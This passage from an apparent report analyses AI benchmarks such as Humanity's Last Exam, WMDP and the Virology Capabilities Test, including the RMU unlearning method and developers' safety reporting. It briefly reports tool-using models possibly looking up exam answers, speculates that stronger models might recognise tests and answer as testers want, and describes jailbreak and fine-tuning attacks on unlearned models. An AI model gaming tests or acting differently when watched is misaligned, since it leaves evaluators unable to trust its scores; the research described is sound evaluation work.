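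FutureHouse had built a competing biology test and used its own software for the first check, so it was not neutral. In response, Humanity's Last Exam reported a separate review of its biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the official answers, and announced that revisions would continue. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts expert disagreements and the other counts answers contradicted by published research. But even 18 percent is nearly three times the error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

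An error rate of 29 percent in biology, medicine and chemistry would affect only about 5 points out of 100 on the whole exam, because biology and medicine make up 11 percent of it and chemistry 7 percent. The larger worry is that the subjects FutureHouse didn't check may have similar errors, since the filter worked the same way in every subject.

Public criticism from another nonprofit did not seem to deter companies from adopting the exam. Baack and colleagues point out that more than 60 percent of the exam's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after the audit. Only about five of the exam's first eleven months came after it. Developers may not have known about the audit, or may have reasoned that a flawed test is still useful for comparing models if they all face the same flaws. Either way, a benchmark's popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

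### Scores in 2026

The exam came ninth in the 2025 popularity ranking, and developers still reported scores on it in 2026. R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's model reports and OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5. Vellum, a software company, reproduced the figures from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
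|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |

Memorised or leaked answers are a bigger problem when a model has tools to search the web and run code, since the questions are public. According to a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

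Scores without tools rose from below 10 percent to about 60 percent in less than two years. The best scores with tools hardly moved between April and September 2026. With 2,500 questions, the standard error is about one point, so 64.7, 64.5 and 65.0 percent are effectively the same. Other tests saturated over the same period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best models scored 2 percent on the original version of that benchmark in November 2024. Errors in the exam's answer key may explain part of the difference. If 18 percent of the key were wrong in every subject, a perfect model would score only 82 percent, and the remaining gap might consist largely of obscure facts. Nobody has shown this, but if true, it would make the exam a poor guide to further progress.

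Humanity's Last Exam may also be losing its place in launch tables. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.1 had none for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began its GPT-6 Astra announcement by highlighting tests of science and office tasks, mathematics, abstract puzzles, computer use and hacking. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened with achievements instead of exam results, including solutions to two problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its table compared the models on 15 lines of scores. The scores discussed in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) were mostly for coding, office work, cybersecurity and protein design, and none was for Humanity's Last Exam.

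These companies now sell their models as agents that finish long jobs, and a score on a closed-ended exam does little to advertise that ability. The exam's builders could not have prevented this by writing better questions.

### A smaller version in a public index

Outside testers have kept a version of the exam in use. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on many developers' models, combines nine benchmarks into a single score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a "legacy" test, which no longer counts towards the score. The legacy list also includes MMLU-Pro and the three most popular benchmarks of 2025 (AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench), which counted towards the score for little more than a year.

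In place of the original, the index includes HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions, half of them on knowledge and half on reasoning. Models write their own answers, and another model judges whether each one matches the key. The index is a weighted average, and HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10 percent:

index = 0.10 × (HLE-Diamond score) + 0.90 × (weighted average of everything else).

A model that gains 10 points on HLE-Diamond therefore gains 1 point on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model an index score of 65, the highest of 74 models, against a median of 40. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, so Google would have to raise its HLE-Diamond score by 60 points to close the gap through that test alone. A developer that wants a higher rank would do better to work on coding or office tasks, which together make up half of the index.

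Inclusion in the index affects whether scores are reported more than it affects the direction of AI development, because Artificial Analysis publishes a score even if the developer leaves the test out of its announcement.

### Whether capability tests speed up capabilities

Critics of this kind of work object that if metrics drive the field, as Hendrycks and Woodside argue, then a popular test of knowledge and reasoning drives it towards models that know more and reason better. People who fear powerful AI would then be helping to bring it about sooner.

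Some of the evidence comes from the tests' builders. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped MMLU would be an "enduring and informative goalpost" and recommended using it to find a model's blind spots, the first step to fixing them. Yue said Humanity's Last Exam "provides a roadmap for future research and development". The Center required entrants to its SafeBench competition to separate safety from capabilities, a condition that would have been hard for a general-knowledge exam to meet.

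Scale AI's role strengthens the objection. The company sells training data and tests to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits when they want their models to answer harder expert questions. The exam also put it in contact with nearly 1,000 experts who could write such questions. Its commercial interest diverges from the Center's stated mission, though this does not mean that Scale AI designed the exam to win business.

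It is much harder to show that either test accelerated anything. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 percent on MMLU before any developer could have aimed at the test, simply because it was bigger than its predecessors. Companies have since had strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, and they had 231 benchmarks to feature in 2025 alone. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose along with scores on many other tests, as general progress would produce without any help from the exam. To test the objection fairly, a study would need to check whether developers improved more on the exam than on similar tests that nobody publicised. No such study has settled the matter, but one more capability test probably had little effect.

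This defence creates a problem for the nonprofits, though, because if a famous benchmark hardly changes what companies build, the case for building safety benchmarks is much weaker too. One possible reply is that an extra test matters more where few exist. Companies already had dozens of ways to measure knowledge and mathematics and would have pursued both anyway, whereas a good measure of some neglected safety problem might be the only one. This reply is reasonable, but it gives no reason to build another general-knowledge exam.

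Hobbhahn told Pillay that it was not a good world in which "philanthropists effectively subsidize billion dollar companies", and that the developers should eventually pay for testing because they create the risk. He was talking about evaluations in general, but his complaint is especially strong for tests that companies use in their advertising.

### "Safetywashing" and the correlation with capabilities

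The Center has its own method for telling a safety test from a capability test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, examines whether benchmarks labeled as safety tests measure anything apart from general ability. It uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of dozens of models on a set of standard capability tests, including MMLU. They put the scores for each test on a common scale and then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. If zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's capabilities score is

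cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ.

This one number accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation across the capability tests. A model that is good at one test is usually good at the others, so using a single number loses fairly little information.

The next step was to rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and to compare the two rankings. For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

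ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are five models, and the safety ranking differs from the capability ranking only in that the top two have changed places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could then climb this "safety" ranking just by training a more capable model.

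Many safety benchmarks turned out to be like this. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, Hendrycks's earlier test of moral judgement, which supplied some of MMLU's questions. The correlation was strongly negative for tests of dangerous knowledge, because more capable models contain more potentially harmful knowledge.

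The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. The MMLU researchers had noticed that GPT-3 was poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match its accuracy well. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, improves when a model gets more answers right as well as when it judges its confidence better, and it correlated very closely with capabilities. A measure that isolates the error in confidence correlated only weakly. Developers who wanted to show progress on calibration could therefore choose the Brier score and get most of the improvement just by making their models more capable.

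Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should report these correlations and concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve by itself. However, the method cannot show that a high correlation is bad. If more capable models really are more truthful, their users benefit, but they would have benefited anyway, so a nonprofit's effort adds little there. A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one. The correlations also come from the models of 2024 and may not hold for much stronger ones, for example if those models can recognise a test and give the answers that the testers want.

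By this method, MMLU is clearly a capability benchmark, since its scores are part of the capabilities score. Humanity's Last Exam, another broad test of knowledge and reasoning, almost certainly is too. Neither is an example of safetywashing as long as people present it as a capability test, as developers generally do. It would be safetywashing if the Center counted the exam's popularity as progress on safety.

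### Informing the public and governments

The builders' main reply to the objection is that society needs to know how fast AI is improving, whatever the cause, and that companies should not be the only ones who can measure it. Scale AI said the exam was meant "to help humans measure AI progress", and "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced it, says it was released to inform policymaking as well as research. Pillay described hard new tests as possible early warning signs and noted that laws such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly depend on evaluations. Michael Chen, a policy researcher at METR, defended even the older quizzes, saying it is still useful to test models' knowledge.

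General-knowledge tests partly serve this purpose. A rise from below 10 to about 60 percent in under two years is easy to explain to a legislator, and it is more striking because the questions were selected from those that earlier models had answered incorrectly. A sceptic who had expected progress to stop in early 2025 would have had to change their mind.

The score is much less useful for deciding what to do. A government cannot tell from a score of 65 percent whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out research on its own, and "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score would not show that a model can do independent research. The exam has no threshold at which anyone should act. The public can also now see models solve famous mathematical problems and finish days of programming work, so an official who wanted to know whether AI was advancing quickly in 2026 did not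 need the exam to find out.

The strongest evidence for the reply would be a government decision that changed because of one of these scores. Pillay's examples of official testing are the American and British institutes' evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of safeguards. For such purposes, governments preferred tests of particular dangers to a test of general knowledge.

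### Reputation and safety practice

The tests have also brought their builders a good deal of recognition. Hendrycks's name is on three of the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025. Humanity's Last Exam linked the Center's name to announcements by leading developers and to the work of researchers at hundreds of institutions. Its title is now familiar enough that *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) parodies it with a set of questions that people find easy. The Center was connected to MMLU only through the people who had made it, but MMLU's fame probably helped the Center persuade researchers and developers to take its next test seriously.

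A benchmark's builder might later use this kind of standing to promote safety, but the standing does not itself change what companies do. In 2025, 74.5 percent of release announcements featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge, and Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmark in any of the announcements. Reporting a score on Humanity's Last Exam did not commit a developer to test for anything else, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard.

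Safeguards can lower a model's score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that could pass risky questions about biology, chemistry and hacking to the less capable Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the exam's questions and still scored 53 percent, a record for that tester.

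In Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5 scored 57.8 percent on the exam without tools, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 59.0 percent. The difference is small and could be due to chance. Still, a company that cared only about its exam score would have removed the filters, and Anthropic kept them for reasons unrelated to the exam.

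## WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test: two tests of dangerous biological knowledge

A model that helps researchers work with viruses might also help someone start an epidemic. General-knowledge exams don't measure that danger, so AI-safety nonprofits have helped build tests that do. Two of these tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test, appear in several developers' model reports.

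WMDP is a four-option quiz on facts about biology, chemistry and hacking that anyone can download, while the Virology Capabilities Test is private and asks about laboratory problems that take practical experience to solve. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety worked on both tests, and four of the nine people who introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 had also worked on WMDP.

### Who built WMDP

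Until 2024, developers tested their models for dangerous knowledge mostly in private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that each private test covered only a few specific routes to a weapon, so a low score was weak evidence about the others. They also objected that outside researchers had no shared measure for their work on making models safer.

The paper has more than fifty authors from 23 institutions. Nathaniel Li worked at the Center for AI Safety and Alexander Pan at the University of California, Berkeley. The senior authors were Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time. Several others worked at SecureBio. The institutions also include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which later reported scores on the test.

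WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 for each of its 3,668 questions. Humanity's Last Exam paid three times as much per question in prizes alone. WMDP is named after weapons of mass destruction, but 1,987 of its questions, or 54 percent, are about hacking. Another 1,273 are about biology and 408 are about chemistry.

The experts first wrote threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through. They then wrote questions about the knowledge needed at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology, they focused on agents that could spread from person to person and cause a pandemic.

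### How the builders kept dangerous details out

A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach that knowledge to its readers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about things that a person with the most dangerous knowledge would probably also know: an earlier step, a closely related topic, or one component of a larger method. The answers can be used to estimate whether a model has the most dangerous knowledge without publishing it.

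Experts in each field then flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts looked at every question in those parts. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the test against American export controls, which restrict the publication of some technical information with military uses.

Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions removed in screening to check whether WMDP is a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge. If it is, a model should do about equally well on the public questions and the more dangerous private ones. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after using a technique to remove its dangerous knowledge. Its scores on the two sets were similar both times.

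This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one small model, and with 122 questions the standard error can exceed 4 points. The same team wrote both sets, so the comparison shows only that the screening didn't spoil the test. It doesn't show that either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together into a working plan. The test is therefore most informative when the score is low, which has become a problem as models have improved. GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent on the biology questions in 2024, and recent models score around 90 percent.

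### From 4,157 questions to 3,668

The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Seven weeks after the paper came out in March 2024, the Center replaced the dataset with a shorter one.

| Part | First version | Later version | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Hacking | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
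| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

The Center's notes on the change survive in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Some hacking questions were so long that the test was awkward to run. Some biology questions had too little potential for misuse, so they tested ordinary biology instead of knowledge an attacker would want. The Center also fixed formatting errors.

According to the notes, people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped with the biology questions. Staff at both companies had evidently examined the test closely within weeks of its release, which is a good sign for a nonprofit that wants developers to pay attention. But that didn't guarantee adoption. Google later reported WMDP scores, while OpenAI has favoured other tests in its reports.

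About a sixth of the biology questions disappeared in the revision, so scores from before and after it aren't strictly comparable.

### How the unlearning method works

Li and colleagues published the test along with a method for unlearning, which means retraining a finished model to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and users can often get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal. If unlearning works, a jailbreak can't extract the knowledge because the model no longer has it.

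The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens, words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU disrupts the activations for dangerous text while preserving those for other text.

The method needs two collections of text, one dangerous and one harmless. For biology, the dangerous collection consists of the published papers behind the WMDP questions, and the harmless one comes from Wikipedia. The method never uses the test questions, since the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole subject, not just the answers to those questions.

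Let a(t) be the activations for token t in the model during retraining, and a₀(t) the activations for the same token in the original model. RMU picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and multiplies it by a number c. It then adjusts the model to make two quantities small:

L_forget = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over the dangerous text

L_retain = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over the harmless text.

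The first quantity is small when every dangerous token produces roughly the same large, meaningless activations, which later layers can't interpret. The second is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. RMU minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain.

A larger α protects general ability more strongly. Li and colleagues set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B and to 350 for a larger model, Yi-34B. They needed to change only three layers, which limited the computation required.

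RMU replaced an earlier version, CUT, which was meant to make the model behave like a novice in dangerous subjects, as the Center explained in AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked by making the activations much larger, so a random direction served as well as the "novice" one.

### What RMU removed

The researchers tried RMU on three open-weight models. They removed knowledge of biology and hacking but not of chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge. Scores in the table are percentages, and guessing yields 25%.

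| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, hacking | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

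In the first three rows, the models lost most of the knowledge they had shown on WMDP but only one or two points on MMLU overall. Three older unlearning methods, tested on Zephyr-7B, either removed less of the dangerous knowledge or did far more damage to the model's other knowledge.

The Center's announcement described the drop as a fall to random chance, which slightly overstates RMU's effect. With 1,273 questions, the standard error at 31 percent is about 1.3 points, so these biology scores are clearly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Either some knowledge survived or the models could still rule out a few implausible answers.

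The last two rows show the main drawback, which is that the models also lost knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security. Gema and colleagues found many errors in MMLU's virology questions, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but those errors can't easily explain a fall from above 50 percent to roughly the level of guessing on the same questions. RMU works best when the harmless text is very different from the dangerous text, so the texts provide little information about where dangerous virology ends and the kind taught to medical students begins.

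Li and colleagues also attacked the retrained Yi-34B with a program that searches for character strings that make a model answer. The program got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the retrained model still produced nonsense after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a powerful chip. However, the researchers tried only one biology prompt and one hacking prompt.

In another attack, Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on text about hacking, and its WMDP score recovered. They concede that RMU may hide knowledge more than delete it, since it changes so few layers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this attack or repeat the unlearning after a customer has trained the model, but a company that publishes the weights can do neither. RMU therefore offers the least protection for open-weight models, which filters also protect least.

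### Why developers used the measure and not the remedy

Researchers took up both the WMDP benchmark and RMU, the unlearning method introduced with it. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* presented a new unlearning method, UUE, and compared it with RMU on WMDP. UUE left less dangerous knowledge than RMU did and slightly higher MMLU scores. But the experiments used Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. Both models are tiny and old by commercial standards, and academic work on a benchmark can continue for years without its results reaching a product.

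There is no public evidence that any major developer has used RMU on a model it released. xAI is the most useful developer to check because it has reported WMDP scores for three models. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes biology as Grok 4's area of highest concern, with abilities well above those of human experts. The company responded with narrow filters that block requests on particular topics related to biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists refusal training, standing instructions to the model and, on some products, filters, but not unlearning.

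The scores also suggest that xAI did not successfully unlearn the material from the released version of Grok 4.6. That version scored 90.0 percent on WMDP's biology questions, while a model that had successfully unlearned the material would have scored not far above 25 percent. xAI turns off its production safeguards before running WMDP, so filters can't affect the result, but unlearning would because it changes the model itself.

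This evidence doesn't show why companies passed over unlearning, but the experiments suggest some likely reasons. Biologists are paying customers, and they wouldn't want a model that had lost its knowledge of introductory virology. OpenAI has a model for them, and its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's usefulness in medicinal chemistry and genomics before discussing its dangers. A company can also adjust a filter quickly and switch it off for a trusted laboratory, but it would have to retrain a model to undo a mistake in unlearning.

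Li and colleagues anticipated the objection about customers and proposed that companies give the public the unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, have the original. Anthropic's arrangement with Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 is broadly similar, but it uses filters instead of unlearning. Little of the credit for that arrangement belongs to WMDP, since the idea of giving different users different access was already circulating in 2022.

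The case suggests that companies adopt a way to measure a risk more readily than a way to reduce it. A company can report a WMDP score by running a multiple-choice test, but adopting RMU would make its product worse in exchange for a reduction in risk that customers can't see.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Working with viruses takes more than knowing facts about them. Experiments fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, and experienced researchers learn to recognise the signs. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes this as knowledge that people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. If novices mostly fail because they lack this knowledge, a model that can supply it is more worrying than one that can only recite facts.

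Jasper Götting and eight colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure this kind of knowledge. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test, and many questions came from problems in their own experiments.

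The Virology Capabilities Test covers methods that could be misused and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, because knowledge of those fields would reveal little about knowledge of virology in particular. It also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous even for a private test.

### Why experts scored only 22.1 percent

Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties. That is lower than guessing would score on WMDP because the two tests use different answer formats.

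Each question lists several statements, any number of which may be true. To get any credit, the person or model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones. A harmless question in the same format might describe a loaf of bread that failed to rise and list five statements about the yeast, water, flour, oven and timing. If three were true, someone who selected only two of them would score zero.

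A question with five statements has 2⁵, or 32, possible selections, so blind guessing succeeds about 3 percent of the time. An expert who judges each statement correctly with probability 0.74, independently of the others, would get the whole question right about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵), which is roughly the average score in the study. The real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't independent, but the calculation shows that an average of 22.1 percent doesn't mean the virologists were ignorant.

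The format magnifies differences between people and models. Raising p from 0.74 to 0.85 doubles the score, from 22 to 44 percent. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original study, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists. On these assumptions, o3 judged about 85 percent of individual statements correctly and a typical expert about 74 percent, a real advantage but smaller than the doubled score suggests. A model also has some advantages that have little to do with laboratory skill, such as never losing patience with a long list.

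Even so, strict scoring makes guessing nearly useless and leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. WMDP had little room left after its first year, while the best model initially scored below 50 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Restricted access and the Frontier Model Forum

SecureBio doesn't publish the full set of questions for the Virology Capabilities Test. The answers give practical advice on making virology experiments work, so a public answer key would be more useful to an attacker than WMDP's. Keeping the questions offline also makes models less likely to memorise them from training data.

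Developers couldn't download the test because it was private, so SecureBio shared it through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023 to work together on the safety of advanced models. Using the Forum made it possible to reach several companies at once without posting the questions online. It may not have been the only route, since xAI wasn't a founder but reported a score within four months of the test's publication.

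SecureBio also runs the test itself on unreleased models, including for OpenAI. This gives the nonprofit a continuing role that WMDP's creators don't have, because WMDP is public and developers can use it without contacting them.

### LAB-Bench, a research test that became a safety test

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how well models handle the daily work of biology research, such as reading DNA sequences, planning how to copy genes and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The laboratory wants AI to speed up biology, so it welcomes higher scores.

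Developers soon used the same questions to test for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can correct a vaccine researcher's protocol can probably correct an attacker's too. OpenAI rewrote one section, ProtocolQA, so that models must write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. xAI also uses an open-ended version, in which the model must name the most important mistake in a protocol.

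In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), xAI reports 87.0 percent on ProtocolQA under the heading of biological and chemical safeguards, but says the result "signals broad scientific competence" and isn't evidence that the model helps with weapons. xAI sensibly treats such scores as a reason for further review, but almost any gain in biology could then count as a warning, and a developer would have to decide case by case which warnings to take seriously.

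Question format matters here as well. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on the multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions (80.7 percent, up from 71.1) but lower on open-ended ProtocolQA (79.6 percent, down from 87.0). Either result alone would be misleading about how much the model's laboratory knowledge had changed.

LAB-Bench is also easy to misattribute. Open Philanthropy paid for it and safety teams use it, but the organisation that built it was not founded to prevent catastrophe. Developers looking for a biology test evidently cared more about whether the questions were useful than about why they were written.

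### Who reports which test

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the safety testing of eight developers. The table below starts from that review and adds 2026 model reports from OpenAI and xAI. Each cell names the models for which the developer reported a test, and a dash means there are none.

| Developer | WMDP | SecureBio's virology questions | LAB-Bench questions |
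|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (single-choice) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | – | GPT-5, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | Grok 4 (text only), Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 |
| Meta | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | – | – | – |

The rows for Anthropic, Google, Meta and the three Chinese companies describe models from 2025 and may be out of date. For Llama 4, Meta said that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help people attack others with such weapons, but gave no details. The three Chinese developers didn't mention any testing for biological or chemical risks.

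Google used a SecureBio test called VMQA, in which each question has only one correct answer, so Google's score isn't comparable with scores from the all-or-nothing format. OpenAI's 2026 report lists "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting", which appears to be the SecureBio questions under another name. It was the only biology or chemistry test in the report on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.5.

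Four developers in the table used SecureBio's private virology questions in some form. Only two used WMDP, which is public, and both also used SecureBio's questions. This suggests that free data is not the main reason companies adopt a test. A company with hundreds of engineers can easily sign an agreement to get a dataset, and it gains more from a hard, realistic test than from a free one.

Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no scores on WMDP or LAB-Bench, although they could have downloaded both for free and published results within a day. They may have run both privately.

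By the end of 2025, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was nearly a default among the leading American developers, and OpenAI and xAI continued to use it in 2026. In a smaller sign of its spread, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes results from both this test and a newer companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use as weapons.

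All of these scores come from model reports, so the tests count as *reported*. xAI also uses them to check its models against the thresholds in its safety framework. It is easier to establish who publishes a score than what it implies about real attacks or whether it has ever changed a company's decision.

### Comparing the scores

Even among companies that report the same test, the numbers often don't line up. xAI's figures show the difficulty within a single company.

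| Test (scores in percent) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 87 to 88 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83 to 85 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| WMDP, hacking | 79 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 to 71 (text only) | 65.5 | 67.4 |

The ranges for Grok 4 show the results for two versions of the model, one for software developers and one for the public website. Their scores on the virology questions differ by 11 points, but much of that difference could be chance. xAI used only the questions without images, and there may be only 107 of those, the number given in Beam's report. Each score would then have a standard error of more than 4 points. Because xAI left out the questions with images, the figures for Grok 4 can't show whether later models improved on the whole test.

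The gain in the virology score from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is also too small to distinguish from chance, because with 322 questions the standard error at 66 percent is about 2.6 points. The biology part of WMDP has more questions and a smaller standard error, about 0.8 points, but its scores have almost stopped changing. Only the hacking score changed by clearly more than chance between the two 2026 models.

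The human baseline varies too. xAI compared Grok 4's text-only scores with the experts' 22.1 percent on the whole test, whereas Beam's report gives the experts 21.1 percent on the text-only part. That one-point difference doesn't matter when the models score around 65 percent. More strangely, Beam's report describes the full test as having 279 questions, not 322, so more than one edition may be in use. People without access to the test can't check which edition a developer ran.

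### Public and restricted questions

That last problem is part of a wider trade-off between keeping questions private and letting outsiders check them. Outsiders found the errors in MMLU and in the biology and chemistry answers of Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. WMDP's questions were also public, and people at two companies noticed the weak biology ones within weeks. Only SecureBio and those it trusts can check the answers to the Virology Capabilities Test. Dozens of virologists contributed to it, so the answers may well be better than those of a test that students copied from the internet, but readers of a model report can't check this themselves.

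Restricted access also excludes some of the people who might make models safer. Academics have used WMDP to compare unlearning methods for more than two years. Its questions have been downloaded about 25,700 times, according to the page for Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A test shared among a few companies can't support research on that scale.

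Because WMDP is public, its builders had to remove material that was too dangerous to publish, including some of what they most wanted to measure. The questions have also been online since March 2024, so later models may have been trained on them. To reduce this risk, the Center offered password-protected copies with the password printed beside the link, which would stop many of the programs that collect training data but not human readers. The copy on Hugging Face, however, is easier to get.

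Memorised answers are a particular problem for a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer could be alarmed by a score of 90 percent when the model had memorised some of the answers, or could dismiss a dangerous model's score as memorisation. On an ordinary capability test, either mistake misleads customers, but on WMDP the first could lead a company to restrict useful research and the second to release a model without enough protection.

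The builders could reduce the problem without making the whole test private. If a model did much better on WMDP's public questions than on the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld, memorisation would be a likely explanation. The comparison would be rough, because the private questions are few and more sensitive than the public ones. Li and colleagues made this comparison for Zephyr-7B, and the two scores matched. xAI's reports don't include it for the Grok models, where it would be most useful because they score around 90 percent.

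## Whether reported scores change company decisions

A developer can publish a score of 90 percent on a test of dangerous knowledge and still release the model as planned. Safety frameworks are supposed to connect test results to action. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all the frameworks in METR's original survey of August 2024 used capability thresholds. A threshold usually describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, and the company's staff have to judge whether a model has it. In 2025 xAI took a more mechanical approach by putting benchmark scores into its framework, including scores on tests from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio.

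### xAI's numerical limits

xAI (2025) first published its framework as a draft in February, with example limits for several tests. Most came with a reference score for comparison.

| Test | Example limit (%) | Reference score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 22.1 (experts), 35.4 (best models) |
| WMDP, biology | 65 | 82.2 (GPT-4) |
| WMDP, hacking | 50 | 55.3 (GPT-4) |
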